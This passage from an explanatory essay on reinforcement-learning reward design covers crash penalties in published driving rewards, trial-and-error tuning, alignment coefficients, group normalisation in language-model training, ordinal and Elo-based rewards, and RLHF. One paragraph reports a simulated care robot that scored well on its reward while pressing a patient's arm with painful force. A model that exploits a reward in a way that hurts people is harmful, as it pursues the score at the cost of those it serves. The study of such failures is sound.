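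A third view treats reward as a training signal, not a utility. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward reinforces whatever led to it during training, and that the trained agent need not aim at reward. In a simple policy gradient method, for example, the actions in an episode become more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the size of each adjustment. The sizes of the rewards therefore affect what the agent learns, but the agent doesn't have to represent or want them.

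The theorems concern which policy is best, not which policy a training method will find. A reward function can therefore represent exactly what its designer wants while training produces an agent that pursues something else. Abel and colleagues distinguish rewards that define a task from rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn it, and they study only the first. Shaping, an example of the second kind, can change how quickly an agent learns without changing the best policy.

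The training-signal view also fits how people give rewards. Abel and colleagues cite research by James MacGlashan and co-authors, who found that the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its current state. A trainer might reward a clumsy robot for picking up a pear but give a skilled one nothing for the same act. Her numbers may be good feedback, but if we read them as utilities, we would have to conclude that a pear loses value as the robot improves.

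## How can a designer check the trade-offs in a reward function?

A designer can work out which risks and exchanges the rewards would lead an agent to accept, and ask whether she would accept them herself. This takes only arithmetic, so she can do it before training anything.

### The crash risk behind a penalty

Suppose a self-driving car receives a reward of 1 for completing a kilometre, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. If the chance of crashing on the next kilometre is q, the expected reward for driving it is

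(1 − q) × 1 − 100q = 1 − 101q

Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as q, the probability of a crash per kilometre, is below 1/101. This means driving still has the higher expected reward even if the car crashes about once every 100 kilometres, although a penalty of 100 looks severe next to a reward of 1.

With a penalty of P, driving is worthwhile until the risk of a crash reaches 1 in P + 1 per kilometre. A designer who would tolerate a crash on at most one kilometre in a million therefore needs a penalty of 999,999.

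| Reward for a crash | Crash risk per kilometre at which driving stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 2 |
| −100 | 1 in 101 |
| −10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| −999,999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

All four rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. To choose among them, the designer needs to know which gamble between a completed kilometre and a crash is as good as staying parked. Working out that gamble from the reward numbers reverses the lottery method for finding von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which derives the numbers from the gamble.

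A crash may lower a trip's return by more than the crash penalty. If a crash ends the episode, the car also loses the rewards it would have earned on the rest of the trip, so comparing the returns of whole trips is more reliable.

### Published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared whole trips under reward functions that other researchers had published. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function and the related settings, so they got the missing details from the authors. They could make the comparison for nine of the 10 reward functions.

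Their first test compares staying parked with a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return. One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 1,003 for a successful drive, 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

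The two remaining rewards rank the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each one accepts. One was for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns about −10.1, and waiting until time runs out returns −1. If p is the chance of success at which the car is indifferent between trying and waiting, then

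−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

and so p is about 0.83. That is roughly five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, the reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 0.11 kilometres. The other reward, for driving through crowds, accepts a crash every 1.02 kilometres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash when they are legally drunk. Under the stricter of the two rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable, so the drunk teenagers crash roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. The car in our example would need a crash penalty of about 2,000 to make the acceptable crash rate match theirs.

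These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. The comparison is also somewhat harsh, because intersections and crowds are probably more dangerous per kilometre than the average road. But the extra danger is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

Researchers have a practical reason to set low penalties for crashes. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defining the task shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest keeping a realistic penalty in that reward but training with a smaller one at first, then raising it as the agent improves. They did not try this, and they left it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass their tests.

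### Exchange rates between unlike things

Driving also involves comfort, fuel use, obeying the law and progress toward the destination, and the reward function has to set exchange rates among them. Even progress is hard to score. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels. Most passengers would value half a trip at much less than half the value of a complete one.

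They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add the amounts without choosing weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger and we ignore other costs, driving is worthwhile as long as the risk is below one death per 11.6 million kilometres. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it has the same drawback as Kaldor's compensation test, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have.

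The problem persisted after these early papers. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers on autonomous driving paid too little attention to designing rewards, and that combining conflicting objectives was difficult.

### Numbers chosen by trial and error

Designers often choose reward numbers by training an agent, watching what it does, adjusting the numbers and trying again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them had refined their latest reward function this way.

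Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design rewards for a simple game. An agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each expert chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's final rewards failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

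The main cause was that experts scored how good each state was (83% of them did this) without working out how the scores would add up. One expert chose −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These scores rank the four states reasonably, but an agent that stands at the water, hungry, earns 0.5 per step. Eating would raise that by 0.5 per step, while walking back hungry and thirsty would lower it by 0.55 per step.

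| Distance from water to food | Average gain from a trip to eat | Average loss from walking back thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | About 3.6 | About 1.5 |
| 9 steps | About 1.9 | About 3.4 |

These figures are rough and ignore discounting. When the food is 9 steps away, the agent usually gets thirsty before reaching it, so its best policy is to stay by the water and never eat. Booth and colleagues found the same result by computing the best policies. The rewards work in only one of the two layouts, although the ranking of the states is the same in both.

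Trial and error can also fit a reward function to the training method. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, using a discount factor of 0.99 and then 0.8, and each time ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did at the real task. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07, on a scale from −1 (they disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair). In the study with experts, 15 of the 22 whose work could be tested had abandoned a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than their final choice.

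This evidence comes from one small game, but it's a good reason not to treat tuned rewards as a record of what the designer values. A number may be large because the outcome matters or because a large number helped the algorithm learn faster. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn it.

Some researchers now use a language model for the trial and error. It writes the reward function as a short program and revises it after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. Most of the programs are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights, so the model sets exchange rates as a human designer would.

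The results also show why watching an agent isn't enough. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. Two people rated how well robots had completed their tasks, and their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple jobs such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for caring for patients. A designer can find the problem without having to see it by calculating how much force a scratched itch would offset in the reward.

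### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

People often find it easier to rank outcomes than to name a penalty. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to calculate a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A person ranks some trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same options by expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, with an adjustment for ties. If there are no ties, it is

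(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / number of pairs

They illustrate this with a car whose return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The table also shows what happens if we double the crash penalty.

| Option, from best to worst for the person | Return if a crash is −50 | Return if a crash is −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 10 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 |
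| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | −1 |
| Certain crash | −50 | −100 |
| Coefficient | 0.67 | 1 |

With a penalty of 50, the reward function ranks five of the six pairs as the person does but ranks the gamble above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1, because the reward function puts the three certain outcomes in the same order as the person does. That order alone can't show whether the trade-offs between them are wrong.

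Doubling the penalty also produces a perfect score, but the car would still accept any crash risk below 1 in 11, while the person may want a limit of 1 in a million. The coefficient detects a wrong trade-off only if the test includes a choice where the reward function ranks the options differently from the person. It also counts every pair equally, so ranking two nearly identical safe drives in the wrong order lowers the score as much as ranking a crash above staying parked.

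Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant. It also doesn't change under potential-based shaping, as long as the designer compares only options with the same starting conditions. This is a strength because both changes are harmless. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that a narrow sample of trajectories can hide disagreements elsewhere, and recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour.

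A study tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for a game of food and water. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking came from the game's true objective, so the study didn't test what happens when a real expert ranks inconsistently.

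Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners chose eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences by comparing pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time otherwise. Both groups could see the return of every clip, so the benefit came from the coefficient itself. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

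The same paper describes how to train a reward function to maximise the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case where training counts only the order of each pair, a reward function is optimal exactly when it orders every pair correctly. Reward functions that imply very different crash risks can all meet that condition.

### Clipped and rescaled game scores

A designer also has to check what the training software does to her numbers. In 2013 and 2015, researchers at DeepMind published agents that learned to play many Atari games. Point scales vary widely between games, so the researchers clipped the rewards, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same training settings for every game, but it removed the differences in size between rewards within each game. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 10 points and eating a ghost earns at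 least 200. After clipping, both earn 1, so the agent has no reason to chase a ghost when a pellet is closer.

Clipping turns a strict preference for ghosts over pellets into a tie, so it doesn't even preserve the ranking. In 2016, DeepMind researchers introduced a method called Pop-Art that tracks the average and spread of the returns an agent is learning to predict and rescales them accordingly. The rescaling is a positive affine transformation, so a ghost is still worth at least 20 pellets.

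### Scores from an AI judge

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they use a second model to score each answer from 1 to 10. They then train the first model to get a high average score, so the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. A style of answering that always scores 7 beats a bolder one that scores 10 half the time and 3 the rest, but it would lose if we squared the scores. A developer could check the scale by reading some answers in each style and deciding which she would rather give to users.

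Many developers don't use the raw scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 model, released in 2025, the language model writes a group of answers to the same question. The software then converts each reward r into

(r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely. The table shows what happens to three answers that a judge scores 1, 6 and 10.

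| Scores | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 10 | −1.27 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| Doubled, plus 5: 7, 17, 25 | −1.27 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| Squared: 1, 36, 100 | −1.09 | −0.24 | 1.33 |

Group normalisation cancels any positive affine transformation of the scores, so the judge's unit and zero don't affect training. Squaring the scores keeps the answers in the same order, but training then discourages the middle answer instead of encouraging it. The method therefore treats the scores as an interval scale, whether or not equal gaps between the judge's scores reflect equal differences in quality.

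Normalising also removes information the developer may want. Scores of 7, 7.5 and 7.9 normalise to the same values as 1, 6 and 10, so a question whose answers are all about equally good affects training as much as one whose answers differ greatly. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and co-authors objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and proposed leaving that step out. Without it, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter across questions as well as within them.

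### Pass/fail rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid a judge's scale by giving a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on rewards of this kind.

With only two values, every increasing transformation is affine, because a straight line can always join two points. If we replace 0 and 1 with any numbers c and d, where d is larger, the expected reward becomes

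c + (d − c) × chance of passing

The policy with the highest chance of passing therefore stays the best, provided that each attempt gets exactly one reward and there is no discounting. Because there is no outcome between passing and failing, ranking the two is enough to determine the best policy.

The same difficulty arises when a developer combines tasks. Suppose a change to a model raises its pass rate from 50% to 60% in mathematics but lowers it from 80% to 65% in programming. The change is bad if a pass counts equally in both subjects, but good if a pass in mathematics counts twice as much as one in programming.

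Group normalisation can set such weights without anyone choosing them. If a model passes a question with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a pass rate of 50% and 0.3 for a pass rate of 10%. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes a small gain in the pass rate count about 1.7 times as much on the harder question.

The same problem arises within a single task when a developer gives partial credit. Suppose she gives 1 to a program that passes all its tests, 0 to one that doesn't run, and some credit to one that runs but fails a test. A cautious approach always produces a program that runs but fails a test, while an ambitious one produces a program that passes 30% of the time and doesn't run otherwise. The ambitious approach earns more on average if the partial credit is 0.2, and the cautious one does if it is 0.4. The developer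 can set the credit by deciding what chance of a program that passes, with the risk of one that doesn't run, would be as good as a program that is certain to run but fail a test. That chance is the credit.

Rewards for separate steps also add up. If a grader gives 0.2 for each valid step in a proof and 1 for a correct final answer, ten valid steps with a wrong answer earn 2, while three valid steps with a correct answer earn 1.6. A developer who wants every correct answer to score higher than any wrong one must limit the total credit for steps to less than 1, or make the final answer worth more than the steps can earn in total.

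## Can an agent learn from rankings instead of numerical rewards?

An agent can learn from rankings, but a ranking doesn't determine how to combine rewards from different steps or how to weigh good outcomes against bad ones when chance is involved. Each method needs another source for that information, often a count of how many times one outcome beats another. In several methods, these counts function like ordinary numerical rewards.

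### Scores from a reference path

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) studies tasks in which the designer can rank the rewards but can't say how large they are. One example is a robot crossing hostile ground, where each step is safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. The robot can't add up these risk levels, but it can count how many steps of each kind a route contains.

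To compare the counts, Weng has the designer choose a reference point, such as a path she considers acceptable. Each risk level's score is the share of steps on the reference path that are no safer than that level. The table shows the scores for two possible ten-step reference paths.

| Risk level | Steps on path 1 | Score from path 1 | Steps on path 2 | Score from path 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
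| Mildly dangerous | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Very dangerous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot can take a route with four safe steps and six dangerous ones, or a route with ten mildly dangerous steps. The mixed route wins by 5.2 to 5 with the scores from path 1, but loses by 7.6 to 8 with the scores from path 2. The designer set the trade-off between risks when she picked the path, even though she never wrote down a reward.

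Weng acknowledged that a reference point produces a numerical reward function, which any standard algorithm can then maximise. The advantage is that the numbers have a meaning, since the best route is the one where a randomly chosen step is most likely to be at least as safe as a randomly chosen step on the reference path. A year later, Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* applied the same reasoning to ordinary rewards. A designer who uses equally spaced rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, has in effect chosen a reference point in which every level is equally common. Weng also conceded that his approach replaces the difficulty of choosing rewards with that of choosing a reference point.

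Weng also proved that numerical rewards are hard to avoid if the agent compares histories by how often each reward level occurs. He assumes that the designer's ranking of these counts is complete and transitive, that adding the same reward to two histories never changes which is better, and that enough repetitions of any advantage can outweigh any disadvantage. These axioms imply that each reward level has a score and that the designer ranks histories by the sum of their scores. She could avoid this by giving the best level absolute priority, but then a single top reward would outweigh a hundred second-best rewards.

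### Medians and other quantiles

In his second paper, Weng proposed a criterion that needs no scores for the outcomes. The agent maximises a quantile, such as the median, instead of the average. To find the median, we line up the possible outcomes from worst to best, give each a width proportional to its probability, and take the one in the middle. A more cautious designer could choose the 5% quantile, which is the outcome the agent reaches or exceeds 95% of the time.

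In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) developed a learning algorithm for this criterion and tested it on a simple model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* They rank the final results of whole episodes, so the agent never has to add rewards. They also note that companies already use quantiles. Amazon, for example, reports optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services because it wants nearly all customers, not just the average one, to get good service.

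To find a quantile, the agent needs only the order of the outcomes and their probabilities, but the designer has to choose which quantile to use. The agent may also want to change its plan partway through. The table adapts an example of Weng's in which outcomes are bad, fair or good. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets to use its plan. If the agent doesn't get to use it, the outcome has a 60% chance of being bad and a 40% chance of being fair.

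| Plan | Bad | Fair | Good | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, after winning the toss | 48% | 0% | 52% | Good |
| Cautious, after winning the toss | 38% | 62% | 0% | Fair |
| Bold, before the toss | 54% | 20% | 26% | Bad |
| Cautious, before the toss | 49% | 51% | 0% | Fair |

The cautious plan has the better median before the toss, but the bold plan has the better median once the agent has won the toss. This reversal violates the independence axiom and prevents the agent from finding the best plan by working backwards from later choices, as standard algorithms do. Gilbert and Weng deal with this by having the agent choose a policy at the start and keep to it.

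### Choosing the action with better rewards more often

In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz adapted Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values, to ranked rewards. For each action in each situation, their agent keeps a tally of how often each reward level follows, with later rewards counting for less. It divides each level's count by the total to get probabilities. An action's value is the chance that a reward drawn from its tally beats one drawn from another action's tally, averaged over all the other actions. A tie counts as half a win.

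This makes the value of an action depend on what else is available. Suppose the orchard robot ranks a melon above a pear, a pear above an apple, and an apple above nothing. It can take a pear or open a crate that holds a melon 60% of the time and is otherwise empty. The crate beats the pear 60% of the time, so the robot opens the crate. If it can also take an apple, which the pear always beats, the pear's average win rate rises to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, while the crate's stays at 0.6. Adding an apple that the robot would never choose therefore makes it switch from the crate to the pear. Like the diner who switches from fish to steak when the pasta runs out, it violates axiom α.

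Zap and colleagues say they use ranked rewards partly because curing many patients shouldn't make up for one death, but their rule doesn't prevent this. Under the rule, a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills the other 10% beats leaving every patient's condition unchanged, by 0.9 to 0.1. They suggest that a designer could add a policy of avoiding the lowest level completely, but that would be a separate rule.

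Zap and colleagues tested the method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum called Acrobot. It generally did about as well as standard methods using the original rewards. In the longer Acrobot test with neural networks, both methods succeeded in nearly every episode, but the ordinal method took about twice as long to compute. Standard learning succeeded only about 60% of the time when they subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100.

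That last result is weaker evidence for ordinal rewards than it seems, because the change is a positive affine transformation. Acrobot normally gives −1 per step and 0 for reaching the goal, and the change made these 0 and 0.01. With discounting, reaching the goal sooner earns a higher return in both versions, so they have the same best policy. The test showed that the learning algorithm was sensitive to the unit and zero of the rewards. It couldn't show whether unequal spacing between reward levels matters, because there were only two levels.

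### Ordered levels in an AI judge's scores

More recently, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) applied ordered levels to language models in *ODRPO*, which studies training with an AI judge that scores answers from 1 to 10. To check how consistent such a judge is, they first had it score the same eight answers to each of 1,000 questions 16 times. The median agreement was only 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the judge ranks the answers the same way every time.

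To limit the effect of this noise, Patel and colleagues split each score into pass/fail tests of whether the answer scored at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. They normalise the results of each test separately and then add them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, averaged 0.481 on three benchmarks when trained with their best variant, compared with 0.469 when trained with ordinary group normalisation.

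Summing across the tests makes the result depend again on the gaps between the judge's scores. If three answers score 1, 6 and 10, the middle answer passes five tests that the worst one fails, and fails four that the best one passes. Its total is slightly positive, so training encourages it. If the scores are 1, 2 and 10, the order is the same, but the middle answer fails eight tests that the best one passes. Its total is negative, so training discourages it. For three different scores, the totals match those from ordinary group normalisation except in overall size. In larger groups, the tests have different weights. In a group of eight, a test that only one answer passes counts about 1.5 times as much as a test that half of them pass, before any further weighting.

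*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people choose from ordered labels to show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Each label corresponds to a range of differences in reward, and the training process learns the boundaries between these ranges from the data instead of fixing them in advance. Although the labels are ordinal, the learned rewards are still numbers with meaningful differences.

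### Elo ratings for whole trajectories

Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, cite Hicks and Allen as their inspiration. They treat trajectories as players in a tournament. An expert compares two trajectories, the better one wins, and the program updates their Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rate players. If trajectories A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

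E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/η))

where η sets the unit, and is 400 in chess. (This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units.) After the comparison, the program changes A's rating by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Ju and colleagues set K to 4% of η.

Suppose trajectory A is rated 1600 and trajectory B 1500, with η = 400 and K = 16. A's predicted chance of winning is 64%, so a win adds 16 × 0.36 = 5.8 points to its rating and a loss subtracts 10.2. The rating applies to a whole trajectory, but the agent has to learn which actions to take, so Ju and colleagues divide the change equally among the steps. They derive the equal split by assuming that the errors in the steps' ratings are independent and follow the same distribution. If A has 100 steps, a win raises the estimated long-term rating of each action by 0.058. A good shot and an idle moment in the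 same game get equal credit, so the agent must see many games to tell them apart.

The expert only gives a ranking, but the agent maximises an expected rating, so the gaps between ratings affect its choices, as they did with the orchard robot's rewards. The method therefore uses ordinal data to learn a cardinal objective. It also assumes that a trajectory's rating is the sum of the ratings of its steps. As with the flat hunter's scores, this requires the parts to be independent.

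Elo ratings get their spacing from how often one player beats another. Ju and colleagues compared trajectories using rules based on score and length instead of human experts, so the same trajectory in a pair wins every time. No finite rating gap corresponds to a 100% chance of winning, so the gap between the two trajectories would keep growing with repeated comparisons. Its size would depend on K and the number of comparisons, not on how much better one trajectory was.

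Tests of the method used four Atari games, with episodes of up to 5,000 steps. In Pong, the rule ranks episodes by point difference. If two episodes tie on points and the agent didn't win them, the longer one ranks higher. In Space Invaders, the rule ranks episodes by length first and score second. In BeamRider, it ranks them by the sum of score and number of steps, which sets an exchange rate of one point per step before any ranking takes place.

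Ju and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a common policy gradient method, and with methods that divide a final reward among steps. In the abstract they claim that their method outperforms several leading methods, but in the introduction they claim only that it is comparable to them. They also tried five preference rules in Pong. A rule that favoured longer games produced an agent that played longer. They report no satisfactory conclusions for the other rules. These experiments show that an agent can learn from comparisons of whole games, but we learn little from them about human preferences.

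### What the 1934 argument supports

Hicks and Allen's 1934 argument concerns only what people's choices reveal. Ju and colleagues attribute a broader claim to them, that utility is a psychological phenomenon that nobody can measure because it has no reasonable unit. The 1934 argument doesn't depend on the lack of a unit.

Ju and colleagues suggest that agents may not need precise numerical rewards, because people choose by comparing options. But Hicks and Allen's shopper knows exactly what is in each bundle, whereas an agent usually has to choose an action without knowing which trajectory will follow. This difference affects what engineers can conclude from Hicks and Allen's argument.

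### When comparisons form a cycle

Elo ratings also assume that some set of scores can fit the comparisons. This assumption fails if three options beat one another in a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks five outcomes, and three policies produce them with the probabilities below, which come from an example by Weng.

| Policy | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
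| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 49% | 0% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

If we draw one outcome from each policy and compare them, A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time. But C beats A 74% of the time, because C wins whenever it produces the best outcome and also when it produces the fourth and A produces the worst. Scores can't represent these results, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The judge's ranking of the outcomes is transitive, so the cycle comes only from comparing policies by how often they win. Combining several people's judgements can also produce cycles, as with the town's votes on its park, library and pool.

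Weng concluded that this way of comparing can't define rational preferences. Another response is to choose among the options at random, with probabilities set so that the choice wins at least half the time against every option, counting ties as half a win. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), by Miroslav Dudík and co-authors, named such a set of probabilities a von Neumann winner. In this example, the probabilities are about 92% for B and about 4% each for A and C.

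With a finite number of options, a von Neumann winner always exists. Suppose two players each choose an option, and the player whose option wins the comparison wins the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player has a mixture of options that guarantees the highest chance of winning they can secure against any opponent. Both players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage, and that guaranteed chance must be 50%.

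In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and co-authors applied this idea to language models. They first trained a model to predict which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer. They then trained the language model towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game, since neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. A penalty also kept the language model close to its original behaviour. Because the preference model compares answers in pairs, it doesn't need to score them individually, and it can represent a cycle of preferences.

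The method still needs numbers, but they are probabilities of winning. Knowing only which policy wins more often in each pair isn't enough. For example, if C beat A only 51% of the time, the von Neumann winner would choose all three policies equally often instead of nearly always choosing B.

### Winning often and losing badly

The probability that one action beats another doesn't measure the margin. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 1 with a probability of 90% and −20 with a probability of 10%.

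| Measure | Safe action | Risky action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | −1.1 | Safe |
| Chance of beating the other action | 10% | 90% | Risky |
| Median reward | 0 | 1 | Risky |
| 5% quantile | 0 | −20 | Safe |

The von Neumann winner always takes the risky action, and would still do so if the loss were 20 million. Similarly, suppose one driving policy arrives a minute early nine times in ten but crashes the tenth time, while another always arrives safely on time. An agent that learns only from which of two trips went better would prefer the first policy. An agent that maximizes the 5% quantile of outcomes would choose the second, but it would ignore a crash risk of 4%.

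Most people would rank the two driving policies the other way if we described the risks and asked them to choose. This suggests that the agent has overlooked something, although someone who believes that outcomes have only an order could reply that the loss of 20 has no meaning. When people compare the policies as lotteries, their choice reflects how strongly they want to avoid the crash, which a comparison of two finished trips doesn't show. So the problem is partly that the judge is asked to compare finished trips instead of policies.

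Numerical rewards don't always solve the problem. Yu found that an agent trained with standard group normalisation chose the risky action in all 20 runs of this example, while one trained without it chose the safe action. Normalisation can remove information about how much better one result is than another. In a group of two, it always gives the better result 1 and the worse one −1, however much they differ.

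### Comparisons at each step

Yu's own method learns from comparisons without fitting a reward model. The agent runs several trajectories from the same starting point. At chosen times, a judge takes each pair of trajectories still running and compares what happened in them from then on. An action's credit is the number of comparisons its trajectory wins minus the number it loses, divided by the number of opponents. With three wins and one loss, the credit is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

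Any increasing transformation of the remaining returns leaves the credits unchanged, because it doesn't change which trajectory wins, but transforming the rewards for single steps can still change the credits. On average, the method replaces an action's remaining return with its rate of wins minus losses against the agent's other trajectories. The agent's current behaviour is therefore the reference point, which moves as the agent learns. Yu warns that, with several steps, these updates may not maximise any single quantity.

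The results depend on the task. The table compares average final scores over ten runs on two simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. The self-play method compares whole trajectories, as in the game that defines the von Neumann winner.

| Method | Spacecraft | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Group updates with numerical returns | 252 | 1,622 |
| Yu's comparisons at each step | 262 | 1,481 |
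| Self-play on whole trajectories | 102 | 1,310 |
| Reward model learned from the same comparisons | 205 | 2,371 |

Discarding the sizes of the returns made no detectable difference when Yu compared his method with group updates. But PPO, which used numerical rewards and learned to estimate the value of each state, scored 4,488 on the cheetah task. Adding a similar estimate, learned from comparisons, raised Yu's score to 2,196, less than half of PPO's. The learned reward model did worse on the spacecraft task, where it accounted for only 70% of the comparisons.

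In these experiments, a program produced the comparisons from numerical returns, so the results show that an algorithm can learn without the sizes of the returns, but not that it can learn a task for which nobody has written a reward. To test that, Yu added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad, omitted it from the reward function and described it in words to an AI judge. Agents trained on the judge's comparisons ended on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash, but they landed successfully in only 27% of all episodes. Agents trained on comparisons derived from the true objective landed successfully in 92%. Most early attempts end in crashes, and the judge did little better than chance at telling which of two similar crashes was worse.

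## Do human comparisons show how much better one AI answer is than another?

Comparisons show which of two answers people choose, and how often. A developer can use those frequencies to estimate how much better one answer is only by assuming something about why people's choices vary. Under the usual assumption, a large gap between two scores means that nearly everyone would choose the higher-scoring answer, but that answer may be only slightly better.

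### How developers train on comparisons

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version. It starts from a reference model, a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
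2. The developer trains a reward model on their choices. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model produces a score.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The penalty helps the language model keep the abilities it already has. The training maximises

average reward − λ × distance from the reference model

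where λ is the weight of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. A whole answer gets a single reward, so there are no steps to add up, as there were for the orchard robot. But the training averages rewards over all the answers the model might write and over all the prompts, and these averages depend on the sizes of the scores.

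The sizes come from the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, it sets

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. If people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is log 3, or 1.10. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is 2.20, twice as large. At 99% it is 4.60.

### Why people's choices vary

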